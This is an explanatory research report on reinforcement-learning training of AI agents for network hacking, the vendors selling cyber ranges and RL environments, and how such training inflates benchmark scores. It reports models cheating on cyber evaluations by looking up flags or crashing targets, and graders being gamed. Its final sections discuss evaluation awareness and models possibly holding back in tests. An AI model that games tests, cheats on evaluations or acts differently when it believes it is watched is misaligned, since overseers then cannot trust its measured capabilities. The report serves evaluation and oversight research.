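The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and separately had the model propose several commands at each step and choose the best. These methods did no better than the others, and none of the methods added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of open-source software, but on a live network that many would probably attract attention.

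Wallace and colleagues looked into why training had helped so little. In a similar experiment on biology, most of the improvement had come from removing refusals and teaching the model to browse. On the hacking tests, gpt-oss had never refused, even before training. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands could run, wasted time on slow ones, mishandled its tools, abandoned promising approaches and guessed at answers. Since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent, the researchers weren't surprised that more training on CTFs added little. Academic experiments on smaller open models found larger gains, perhaps because those models had more basic problems with tools left to fix.

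The experiment is good evidence that general weaknesses were holding gpt-oss back, but it was a weak test of practice on networks. The model trained only on CTFs, never on a range. A test on which every model scores zero also can't detect small improvements. On the CTFs, the researchers scored whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, which can hide a gain in reliability. If a model went from solving a challenge 20% of the time to 50%, its score would rise only from 93% to nearly 100%. The researchers also acknowledged that their training set was small and contained no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

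### Why stronger models could respond differently

In OpenAI's February 2026 results, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Thinking, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex all passed the same five network scenarios. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 had succeeded without hints, though OpenAI may have adjusted the scenarios since then.

Three of those four models came before the one that OpenAI described as its first trained directly to find vulnerabilities. Their success is the best public evidence for the general explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the models may have practised on CTFs or other security tasks that OpenAI didn't count as direct training. The gpt-oss experiment shows that OpenAI could already run RL on hundreds of CTFs by August 2025.

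Better general ability could also make security practice more valuable. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the agent both avoids general blunders and knows the right security techniques, and that the two are independent. The agent's chance of success is then the product of the two probabilities. If practice raises the chance that it knows the techniques from 40% to 60%, an agent that avoids blunders 10% of the time would improve from 4% to 6%, a gain too small to detect in a test of ordinary size. An agent that avoids them 90% of the time would improve from 36% to 54%.

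A stronger model can also learn from ranges on which a weaker one never succeeds. Without credit for partial progress, gpt-oss could not have learned anything from RL on the five scenarios, but Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones often enough to learn from it.

A stronger model may have less left to learn from practising attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on professional CTFs, so more practice on that kind of task might add little. It had more room to improve on networks with defences, where it failed a scenario that required it to avoid setting off too many alarms. It also solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. If practice makes a large difference, it will probably be on tasks like these, where general ability was not enough.

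Yang and colleagues raised a 397-billion-parameter model's CyberGym score by 28 points through fine-tuning, which suggests that large models can still benefit from security training. But the test involved vulnerabilities in single programs, and the model learned by imitation, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning on networks.

### What a developer would have to publish

A developer could answer this question by comparing four versions of a model: one with only the extra general training, one with only the security training, one with both, and one with neither. The numbers in the example above show why it would need all four.

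| | No security practice | Security practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weak general agent | 4% | 6% |
| Strong general agent | 36% | 54% |

Success rises by 50 percentage points from the weakest version to the strongest. Security practice accounts for 18 of those points if the developer adds it last, but only 2 if the developer adds it first. When the two kinds of training strengthen each other, no single percentage correctly describes how much hacking ability comes from practice. The comparison in the bottom row is the most useful for a decision about ranges, because it shows what practice adds to a model that is already a strong agent.

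The experiment needs much the same controls as one on an open model. Every version should have the same harness, token limit and refusal behaviour, and the strong agent without security practice should get an equal amount of training on other tasks. The developer should test all four versions on networks that were not used in training, and report both how often single attempts succeed and whether any attempt did.

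Outsiders would also need to know what the developer counted as security practice. The developer could report the number of tasks and their share of training separately for CTFs, vulnerability finding, exploit writing and attacks on whole networks. Fixing security bugs should have its own category, since it could otherwise be counted as general coding.

Training four versions of a frontier model would be very expensive, but a developer could run the full experiment on a smaller model. With a frontier model, the developer could save a checkpoint before security training begins, continue training from it both with and without security tasks, and compare the two resulting models. That comparison would fill in only the bottom row of the table.

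Developers have reason to keep the details private, because a description of effective attack training would help competitors and possibly criminals. Wallace and colleagues faced the same problem with gpt-oss. They published their general method and results, judging that the value of openness outweighed the risk, but withheld the retrained model's weights. A developer could similarly report how much practice on ranges improved its model without releasing the ranges.

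## Who builds and buys environments for training AI agents to attack?

AI developers build many of their training environments themselves and buy others from start-ups, data suppliers and security companies. Most of the environments sold are for coding and office work. The best-documented product for hacking comes from the security company Bugcrowd, which offers a very large collection of environments that each contain one vulnerable program. Several other companies offer emulated networks on which a customer could train an attack agent, but none has named an AI developer that does so.

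### How the market formed

Barber and Denain recount a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. These were only discussions, so the real figure may be quite different. Even $1 billion would be small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

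More than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Almost all were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Mechanize, which estimated the computing cost of each training task, is one of the companies selling environments.

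Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. A founder told Barber and Denain that the main advantage of these firms is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it.

The large developers seem to buy environments in different ways, though Kourabi and Patel present much of this as belief. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as a new company's first customer, and wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams decide what they need.

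Developers also build environments in-house, and one founder had seen "substantially more" of this recently. Doing so avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps training priorities secret. When Meta took over most of Scale AI, which had been one of the largest data contractors, several other developers mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they requested.

Prime Intellect's public hub is the main exception to this confidentiality. The company pays bounties to people who contribute environments, including some based on well-known benchmarks.

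### Demand in 2026

Investors kept funding environment companies through 2026. Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces, raised $43 million in March, and Mercor agreed to buy it four months later (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Bespoke Labs announced $40 million in funding in July, including an earlier round. Its backers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). At the end of October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato had raised $16 million from investors including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman.

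Sales are better evidence of demand than funding, which shows what investors expect. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, has nine employees. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that four of the five leading American developers of closed models are paying customers, and that annualized revenue is in the "mid-eight figures". If that means about $50 million, and the four developers account for nearly all of it, each pays roughly $3 million a quarter on average. Scale AI wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

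Wu also said that demand continues after the first sale because models stop learning from the old environments as they improve. He estimates that Halluminate has to double the complexity of its products every six to eight months, a three- or fourfold increase each year.

None of these companies specialises in hacking, but their customers, the large AI developers, are also the most likely buyers of environments for training AI agents to attack. These developers already have contracts, budgets and software for buying this kind of product.

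### What an environment costs

Public price information comes mostly from a few interviews:

| Product | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 | Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |
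| One contract | $300,000–500,000 | One researcher at a younger AI laboratory |
| One contract, per quarter | $1 million or more, often | One founder |

The price range for single tasks is the most reliable of these figures. Barber and Denain also mention $20,000 for especially complex software tasks, but say this is rare. Their figure for website copies comes from SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't independently confirm Kourabi and Patel's. The $300,000 figure rests on one person's recollection and could easily be unrepresentative.

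A more faithful copy costs more because it takes more engineering. Kourabi and Patel describe companies that hire overseas developers to imitate the pages of a food-delivery site, which is much less work than reproducing everything Slack can do. Buyers can spread the cost because one copy may support hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the price of each. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies and reuses them for later models. At $20,000 each, those copies would cost several million dollars.

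Tasks are expensive because someone with relevant knowledge has to write them and check that the grader can't be fooled. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. They also heard from a founder whose company could earn more if it produced good tasks faster.

The premium for exclusive rights fits a market with few buyers. If an exclusive contract pays four or five times as much as an ordinary one, a seller needs four or five ordinary customers to earn the same amount from the same product. Most of the start-ups had at most three customers, so exclusivity was the better deal whenever a developer would pay for it.

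These prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of a cyber range, because developers who build a fake Slack have to write an imitation of the product, while those who emulate a network can install the real software. The money for a range is more likely to go on designing the weaknesses, paying for licences and running the machines. No range vendor seems to publish a price for training AI agents.

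### Bugcrowd's vulnerable programs

Bugcrowd started as a crowdsourcing business, in which outside researchers look for flaws in its customers' systems. In May 2026, it launched RL Environments, a product for developers who want models that can "find, exploit, and fix real software vulnerabilities" (Bugcrowd, 2026). The technology came from Mayhem Security, which Bugcrowd had acquired the previous November, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026).

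Each environment contains an open-source program with a real flaw. In an "exploit" task, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a bug report, and has to write a working attack. In a "detect" task, it gets no bug report. In a "patch" task, it has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else. A program checks the result. Bugcrowd says it does not use customer data or its security researchers in the training.

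The size of the collection is uncertain. Bugcrowd claims hundreds of thousands of environments in its launch announcement, but "100,000+" on its product page, *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI*. David Brumley, the company's chief AI and science officer, reported supplying some partner companies with up to 10,000 environments a month, according to a write-up of his conference talk, *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026).

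OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, and DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. A partner that received 10,000 environments a month, the maximum Brumley gives, would pass DeepSeek's total in under three months. Its model may learn less from them, because automatically produced environments can closely resemble each other.

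The volume also suggests that Bugcrowd charges less than most vendors. At $200 each, 10,000 environments a month would cost $2 million, and at $2,000 each, $20 million. Even $2 million a month would be a large contract by the standards of Barber and Denain's interviewees. A vendor whose pipeline needs little human work per environment could charge well below $200, but Bugcrowd doesn't publish its prices.

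Developers are partly paying for the grader. Real programs often contain flaws that nobody planned. Brumley says that half of the hand-made challenges in a DARPA hacking contest had vulnerabilities their creators didn't know about, even though he estimates the contest's design cost $60 million. A grader that accepts only one particular flaw would mark the discovery of another real flaw as a failure. If the grader rewards any crash instead, the model can earn the reward repeatedly with the easiest flaw. Bugcrowd's grader runs each submission and determines which ones reveal different flaws, but people with security expertise still have to inspect transcripts for cheating.

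### Have buyers confirmed any of this?

Bugcrowd says that "leading LLM providers" already use the product, but it names none of them. Its product page quotes an unnamed head of machine-learning infrastructure at a "Frontier AI Research Lab", who says that building even a few hundred environments would have occupied the whole team for years. CTF-Dojo's software built its environments far faster, but it started from ready-made competition challenges, which is easier than reproducing a flaw in ordinary software and building a matching grader. The testimonial is still weak evidence, because it is anonymous and appears on a page meant to win customers.

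Brumley named OpenAI and Anthropic in his talk, but in connection with testing. Bugcrowd worked with both companies to measure how well models exploit flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic evidently let the evaluators use Claude Mythos Preview, which wasn't public at the time and was covered by a confidentiality agreement. This doesn't show that either company also trains on Bugcrowd's environments. OpenAI has said that it directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities, so it needed tasks of this kind, but it hasn't disclosed who supplied them.

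Brumley claimed only that Bugcrowd supplies a steady stream of tasks on which developers can train and measure their models, not that it deserves full credit for the models' progress in security.

### One program or a whole network

Bugcrowd's environments train a model to attack one program at a time. Someone who breaks into a company also has to find out which machines exist, collect passwords, move between computers and remember what has already failed. A model could train on Bugcrowd's whole collection without practising any of these skills. The break-in at the three-machine office doesn't involve a software flaw.

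Finding flaws in individual services can help an agent attack a network, which is how GPT-5.3-Codex got through two of OpenAI's network scenarios. But a developer that wants to train agents for complete intrusions needs whole networks to train them on, and the companies best placed to supply those networks already sell cyber ranges for training people.

Cloud Range makes the most direct offer. In February 2026 it introduced an AI Validation Range with realistic office and industrial networks. Customers can train agents there on "offensive security objectives", according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range*. The examples are scanning networks, finding exposed systems and confirming that a threat is real, which cover the early part of an attack better than the later part. By the official launch in September, the company was focusing on security operations centres,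 the teams that watch a company's network for intruders. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026) still mentions training, but most of the new material is about whether an agent is ready for responsibility.

Hack The Box, whose practice machines featured in the walkthroughs for *Pentest-R1*, launched its AI Range in December 2025. *Benchmarking AI security* (b3rt0ll0, 2025), a post on the company's blog, describes the platform as "not just a testing ground but also a training loop". It records the agent's commands and the system's responses, which customers can use for reinforcement learning. The company also offers to test and refine foundation models, as well as agents, in the same environments that human professionals use (Hack The Box, *Build and scale an AI-augmented cyber workforce*).

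Hack The Box also comes closest to claiming customers that might train AI agents to attack networks. AI laboratories, governments and large cloud companies had used its AI Range by October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (2026). But the article doesn't name them, and it says they "pressure-tested" the platform, which suggests evaluation more than training.

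SimSpace builds ranges for military and corporate security teams and lists "AI model training" among the uses of its platform. In a February announcement, it wrote that "the way you train AI is by testing it" (SimSpace, 2026), though most of the announcement is about preparing staff and checking defensive tools. The next day SimSpace introduced ARIA, software that turns a plain-language description into a working range. If ARIA works as advertised, it would make varied training networks much cheaper to produce.

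| Seller | What the agent attacks or defends | Advertised use for AI | Evidence of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | Single programs | Training | Unnamed model providers |
| Cloud Range | Office and industrial networks | Testing and training | None named |
| Hack The Box | Practice machines and networks | Testing and training | Unnamed AI laboratories, apparently for testing |
| SimSpace | Large emulated networks | Testing and training | None named for AI training |
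| SpecterOps | Large corporate networks | Testing | AISI, for testing |
| CybExer | Cyber range | Testing, in attacking or defending roles | None named |

There is good evidence that companies offer emulated networks for training, but very little that anyone has bought them to train an attacker. The companies' announcements leave out most of what a trainer would need to know, such as how long a reset takes and how many copies can run at once, although SimSpace says customers can set up a range in minutes. "Training" in this marketing may also mean something much less demanding than reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of attempts, such as rewriting an agent's instructions after it fails an exercise.

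Dreadnode gives more detail about rewards and data formats, and it offers *Worlds* explicitly for training, though the networks in *Worlds* are simulated rather than emulated. Smaller groups are also building environments publicly. Indium AI Labs, for example, is working on environments in which an attacking agent and a defending agent train against each other with GRPO, using small open-weight models.

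### Networks that companies build for themselves

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Corma* gives the clearest account of RL on realistic company networks. Sequoia writes that Corma trains its own model for defensive security with "large-scale reinforcement learning" in environments that replicate real enterprise networks, including their tools and background noise. Corma doesn't sell these environments. Sequoia led Corma's first investment round, so its claim that the model beats general-purpose ones needs independent testing. There is less reason to doubt the simpler claim that the environments exist.

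Corma wants to train a defender, which needs attacks to practice against. Sequoia compares the training to chess and Go, where programs became superhuman partly by playing against themselves. It also describes an exercise in which one copy of a model hid a backdoor and another copy looked for it but failed to find it 78% of the time. If Corma uses this kind of self-play in training, its attacker would improve along with its defender.

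Anthropic builds security environments. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer* describes a Cybersecurity RL team that designs and implements reinforcement learning (RL) environments and delivers its work "into production training runs". Desirable qualifications include experience taking part in or building capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions and cyber ranges. The advertisement presents the aim as defensive and gives secure coding and fixing vulnerabilities as its main examples.

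Anthropic's later advertisement for a similar role in Zürich, *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), adds incident response and says the engineer will help decide "what to build, what to partner on, and where to invest". Anthropic is therefore at least open to using outside suppliers in this area.

The advertisements seem slightly at odds with Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its security abilities, but they don't contradict it. The first advertisement has no date, so the team's work may have gone into later models, and Anthropic may not count repairing vulnerabilities as training for attacks. Neither advertisement shows that Anthropic trains models on whole networks. Experience with ranges is also useful for evaluation, which is part of the job.

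### Why sellers of tests drift towards training

A company that has built a realistic test has also built most of a training product, because the two share nearly all their parts. It still has to add fast resets, more copies and more variety, but these are mostly engineering problems, and the company has already paid for the security expertise.

Customers who train agents are also worth more to vendors than those who only test them. At one environment company, requests for RL seem to far outnumber those for benchmarks. A tester can use a good range for years, but a trainer needs harder tasks once its models master the old ones. Vendors can also use their own benchmarks to sell training environments, by showing customers where their models fail. Halluminate measures where models fail at financial work and then builds environments aimed at those weaknesses, and Brumley describes the same method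 for hacking.

SpecterOps, at least in public, offers its ranges only for evaluation. It cites a named endorsement from AISI and calls itself a "neutral, independently operated proving ground". It has a commercial reason to protect that reputation, because a range loses much of its value as a test once developers have trained on it. Yet its product would also suit training quite well. The company has dozens of ready-made scenarios, builds others to order and can run many copies at once. Every scenario has a known route to the goal, so a developer wouldn't waste computing power training on an impossible task.

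Marketing a range for evaluation doesn't stop customers from using it for training, and buyers rarely tell vendors how they use environments. Developers often receive an environment as a container, which they can copy and run as many times as they like without the vendor knowing. SpecterOps, however, offers to host its ranges, and would then probably notice if a customer who had asked for ten attempts made 64,000.

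The vendor would have more trouble noticing supervised fine-tuning. A developer could run what looks like a large evaluation, save the successful trajectories and train another model on them. CTF-Dojo needed only 486 successful trajectories for its training. A contract could forbid this, but the vendor would have to trust the developer or get access to the training records.

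## What does a test score mean if the model trained on the range, or on one like it?

If a model has trained on a range, its score there measures how well it attacks that range. The score overstates how well the model would do on an unfamiliar network, but it may be a fair estimate of what an attacker could do after rehearsing on a copy of the target. How much it overstates depends on how similar the training and test networks are, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of the overstatement for a realistic network of many machines.

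Contamination means that a model trained on material that a tester later uses. It is fairly easy to define for a written quiz, because a question and its answer either were in the training data or weren't, but a network can be partly familiar to a model in several ways.

### Four degrees of overlap

Suppose a model has trained on the three-machine office. If the tester uses the same office, the model can type the administrator's password without looking for it. It could score close to 100% with almost no general ability to attack networks.

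Even if the tester changes the names, addresses and passwords, a model that memorised the route through the range will look much better than it is. A model that learned only the old values may do badly, as several small agents did in NetSecGame when only the addresses changed.

The tester might instead build a different network around the same attack path, perhaps a clinic with twelve machines where a password in a shared document again leads to the administrator account. The model has to explore this network, but training has taught it what to look for. An experienced human penetration tester would look for the same things, because people do leave passwords in shared documents. It's hard to say how much of the score is inflation and how much is skill.

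Even if the network and the attack path are new, the same vendor may have built the test range and the training ranges. Designers have habits, such as where they leave clues and how many dead ends they include. SpecterOps describes its scenarios as the "greatest hits" of the techniques its staff use in clients' networks. That is good for realism, but it makes some overlap between its ranges likely.

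| Training network, compared with the test range | What the model can reuse | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The same range | Passwords, addresses and the whole route | Very large inflation |
| The same range with new names and addresses | The route | Large inflation, or a drop if the model relied on old values |
| A different range with the same attack paths | The order of techniques | Some inflation, mixed with real skill |
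| A different range by the same vendor | The designers' habits | Probably small, and hard to detect |

The last column is informed guesswork. It also assumes that the model trained long enough to learn something from the range, which isn't guaranteed.

A score can rise without any training on the range. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, counts repeated use of the same hidden test as a route to contamination, along with near-duplicates and samples from a common source. Suppose a developer tests five versions of an agent ten times each and keeps the one with the highest score. If every version has a true success rate of 30%, the highest score will average about 4.7 out of ten.

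### Inflated score or fair estimate of the danger?

A bank that wants an AI agent to test its defences needs to know how the agent performs on an unfamiliar network. A score from a range it trained on, or one like it, is too high for this purpose. A government may instead want to know how much damage criminals could do with an open-weight model. Criminals can train the model on ranges too, so a test that leaves out such training may underestimate the damage.

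Developers accept that practice on hacking tasks before a hacking test can be good elicitation or a flaw in the measurement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes fine-tuning, prompting and tools as ways to find the upper bound of the harm a model could cause. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on CTFs for this reason. The Forum also warns that contamination inflates benchmark scores, and that a model may solve some CTFs because it saw published solutions in training.

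What the score means depends largely on whether a real attacker could have prepared in the same way. Few attackers have an exact copy of a company's network, so a score from training and testing on the same range overestimates what most of them could do. Training on common attack paths is much more realistic, because companies run a lot of the same Microsoft software and make the same mistakes with it. An evaluator who leaves out this training could greatly underestimate a capable attacker.

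Outsiders can't retrain a closed model's weights unless the developer offers a fine-tuning service. A criminal customer gets the model with whatever training the developer has already given it. If an evaluator trains the model further on ranges, the score is an estimate of what the developer could build, or what a thief could do with stolen weights.

An evaluator can largely meet both aims by training the model as hard as a determined attacker would on one set of ranges, then testing it on ranges that nobody has used for training. The score then reflects elicitation but not memory of the test. Training on the test range itself and presenting the result as performance on unfamiliar networks would be misleading.

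The Forum also points out that developers have no standard method of elicitation, which makes their results difficult to compare. A model could score six out of ten with no special preparation or after months of practice on similar networks, so the score alone is of little use to the bank or the government.

### Training on the test task

Practice on similar tasks can distort comparisons between models even if none of them has seen the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about test tasks during training. They distinguish it from training on the test data and don't regard it as malpractice. For example, a model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice test will have an advantage over one that never practised the format.

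The researchers compared 56 base models (language models that have not yet learned to follow instructions), with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models that used the same amount of computing in their initial training. The researchers chose that date because developers had begun to mention practices such as adding instruction data to the initial training.

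They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

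As a check, the researchers deliberately created the same gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which raised the scores by about 9 and 22 points. They then removed the gap by giving all the models further practice. On two tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice, which put newer models ahead by 11 or 12 points. The facts in the questions were the same, so the advantage probably came from skill with the format, not from memorised answers.

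A cyber range also has a format that a model can learn. Practice on any range may teach a model to manage long-running commands, to expect that a route to the goal exists, and to put reaching the goal ahead of writing a report about it. Two models with equal knowledge of Windows networks could therefore score quite differently on a range new to both, if only one of them has practised on other ranges.

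Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same, sufficient practice before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

Giving models the same practice on ranges would make comparisons fairer and also serve as elicitation, but it would be hard to carry out. Outside evaluators can't retrain closed models without the developer's help. Fine-tuning on quiz questions took very little computing compared with the models' initial training, whereas reinforcement learning on a large range could require hundreds of copies of the network. A few ranges also wouldn't provide enough practice to outweigh whatever each model had learned before.

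Equal practice shows how models compare after similar preparation, but the bank still needs to know what the model on sale can do now. The evidence for equal practice also comes mainly from short questions with fixed answers. The researchers found similar patterns on five more tests and in 36 instruction and chat models, but they did not test agents on tasks with hundreds of steps.

### A worked example

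In this invented example, a developer trains a model on range A but keeps range B out of all training. An evaluator runs the trained model and an untrained version of it ten times on each range.

| | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Untrained model | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

If the developer published only the 9 out of 10, readers would think the model nearly always breaks in. Training produced six more successes on range A, but that increase does not show what the model learned. The trained model also succeeded six more times on A than on B. This could mean that A is easier, but that is unlikely because the untrained model did about equally well on both. The two models scored the same on B, which suggests that the extra successes came from familiarity with A.

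The relevant result for the bank is 3 out of 10. If a government is worried about an attacker who can build a copy of the target and train on it, 9 out of 10 is a closer estimate of how well that attacker would do. Based on range B, an attacker who can train only on other networks would probably do no better than 3 out of 10.

But that evidence is thin. With ten runs each, equal scores are compatible with a true difference of about 36 percentage points in either direction (a 95% confidence interval), so training on A might have helped a good deal on B without a visible difference in the scores. Range B is also a single network, and repeated runs on it can't show how the model would do on a third network.

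Fisher's exact test helps to judge whether a gap between scores on the familiar range and the held-out one could be luck. It gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true success rates were equal. With ten attempts on each range, 9 successes against 3 give a two-sided probability, or p-value, of about 0.02, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For 6 against 3, the p-value is about 0.37, so a developer whose model solved the familiar range twice as often as the held-out one could fairly say that the difference might be chance. Even 8 against 3 gives about 0.07, above the customary threshold of 0.05.

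More runs would help. At the same success rates, 50 runs on each range would give 30 successes against 15, and a p-value of about 0.005. But at the upper limit of $1,500 for an attempt on AISI's 32-step range, 100 runs could cost $150,000. The evaluator could get more information from each run by counting completed steps as well as full successes. Running the model on several held-out ranges, instead of one range many times, would better show how it performs on unfamiliar networks.

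### Documented cases

The best-documented case of contamination comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes real bugs in 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task. GPT-5 had the official solution and up to 15 turns to draw out what the others had memorized. One model judged how much new detail the answers contained. Where contamination looked strong, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

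All three models could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. For one task, Gemini produced both from the ID number alone. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model supplied it from memorized information about a later version of the software.

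OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve SWE-bench Verified problems they had seen in training, but it didn't estimate how much this raised their scores. Faulty tests made the effect harder to judge, since at least 59.4% of the 138 difficult tasks that engineers reviewed had serious flaws. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores ten days after the Frontier Model Forum listed it among the cyber benchmarks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite.

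OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, on which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Frontier models' success rate on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test for flaws too.

Contamination of SWE-bench could have been accidental, because its bugs and fixes are public and developers train on public code. Private ranges are less exposed to this kind of accident, and the greater risk for them is that someone deliberately turns the test into a training environment.

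In *CyAgent*, Stanford student Katherine Li used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the first part of one challenge from Cybench, the collection of 40 professional CTFs. Li wanted to raise the model's performance on the benchmark, but all of its roughly 80 attempts in the first three hours scored zero. Li rewrote the prompt and ran about 350 more attempts over eight hours, which also scored zero, as did attempts at two other challenges. The model never had a success to learn from, so this attempt to train on a hacking benchmark did not produce an inflated score.

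Vecna Labs had more success with a larger model, which solved four more Cybench tasks after reinforcement learning on Cybench's own task list. This is the closest public example of a hacking score that training on the test may have inflated, but nobody has measured how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks.

Public hubs such as Prime Intellect's make such overlap easy, because a developer can download a well-known benchmark as a training environment with the grader attached. Barber and Denain describe non-exclusive sales of environments. If several laboratories buy the same one, all their models' scores on similar tests might be inflated, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal it.

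Results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart within NIST, are suggestive but less direct. In its report, DeepSeek described its V4 model as competitive with leading American models. CAISI found it weaker on some tests that weren't in that report, including a held-out software engineering test and a set of hacking tasks. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it didn't pick them to make V4 look weak. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would a developer reporting the tests on which its model does best.

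No publicly documented case shows that training on a multi-host range inflated a frontier model's test score. The student project with four vulnerable servers couldn't measure inflation, because its attacker never faced a second network. Developers don't publish lists of the ranges they train on, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

Cheating during a test can also raise a score. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its logged attempts on Cybench, where models looked up flags or solutions online. On CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, models cheated successfully in at least 4.8% of logged attempts by crashing the target instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

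CAISI distinguishes such lookups from contamination in training, since a model can find a solution online even if the test is newer than the model. But training may affect how often models look up solutions. According to The Decoder, AISI found that the tendency to cheat in cyber tests depends substantially on training methods. If a range's grader rewards a shortcut during training, the model may try the same shortcut in a test.

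### Does the model know that it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing this awareness, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test.

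Most of the evidence is about behaviour, not ability. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models showed signs of awareness of being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, as in ordinary use. In capability tests, which include most cyber ranges, the study detected no case of a model saying its alignment was being tested. A model attacking a range might still recognise it as an exercise without considering it an alignment test.

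A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found no systematic effect of such suspicion on outcomes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in another episode, a model guessed that the test called for pouring a liquid and poured it, although it had also considered that refusing might be correct.

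Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether an interaction was a test doesn't show whether it noticed at the time. The paper also cites research in which knowledge about evaluations, gained in training, may have made models behave more safely without their mentioning a test. That research is the closest evidence on whether practice could change behaviour this way, but it doesn't concern cyber ranges.

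Whether practice on ranges makes models more aware of tests is therefore conjecture. After tens of thousands of attempts, a model might associate freshly installed machines, a lack of real users and conveniently placed passwords with a scored exercise. If training never penalised it for setting off alarms, it might attack more recklessly whenever those signs were present. It would then score higher than it could on a guarded network. A model might also hold back in a test, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

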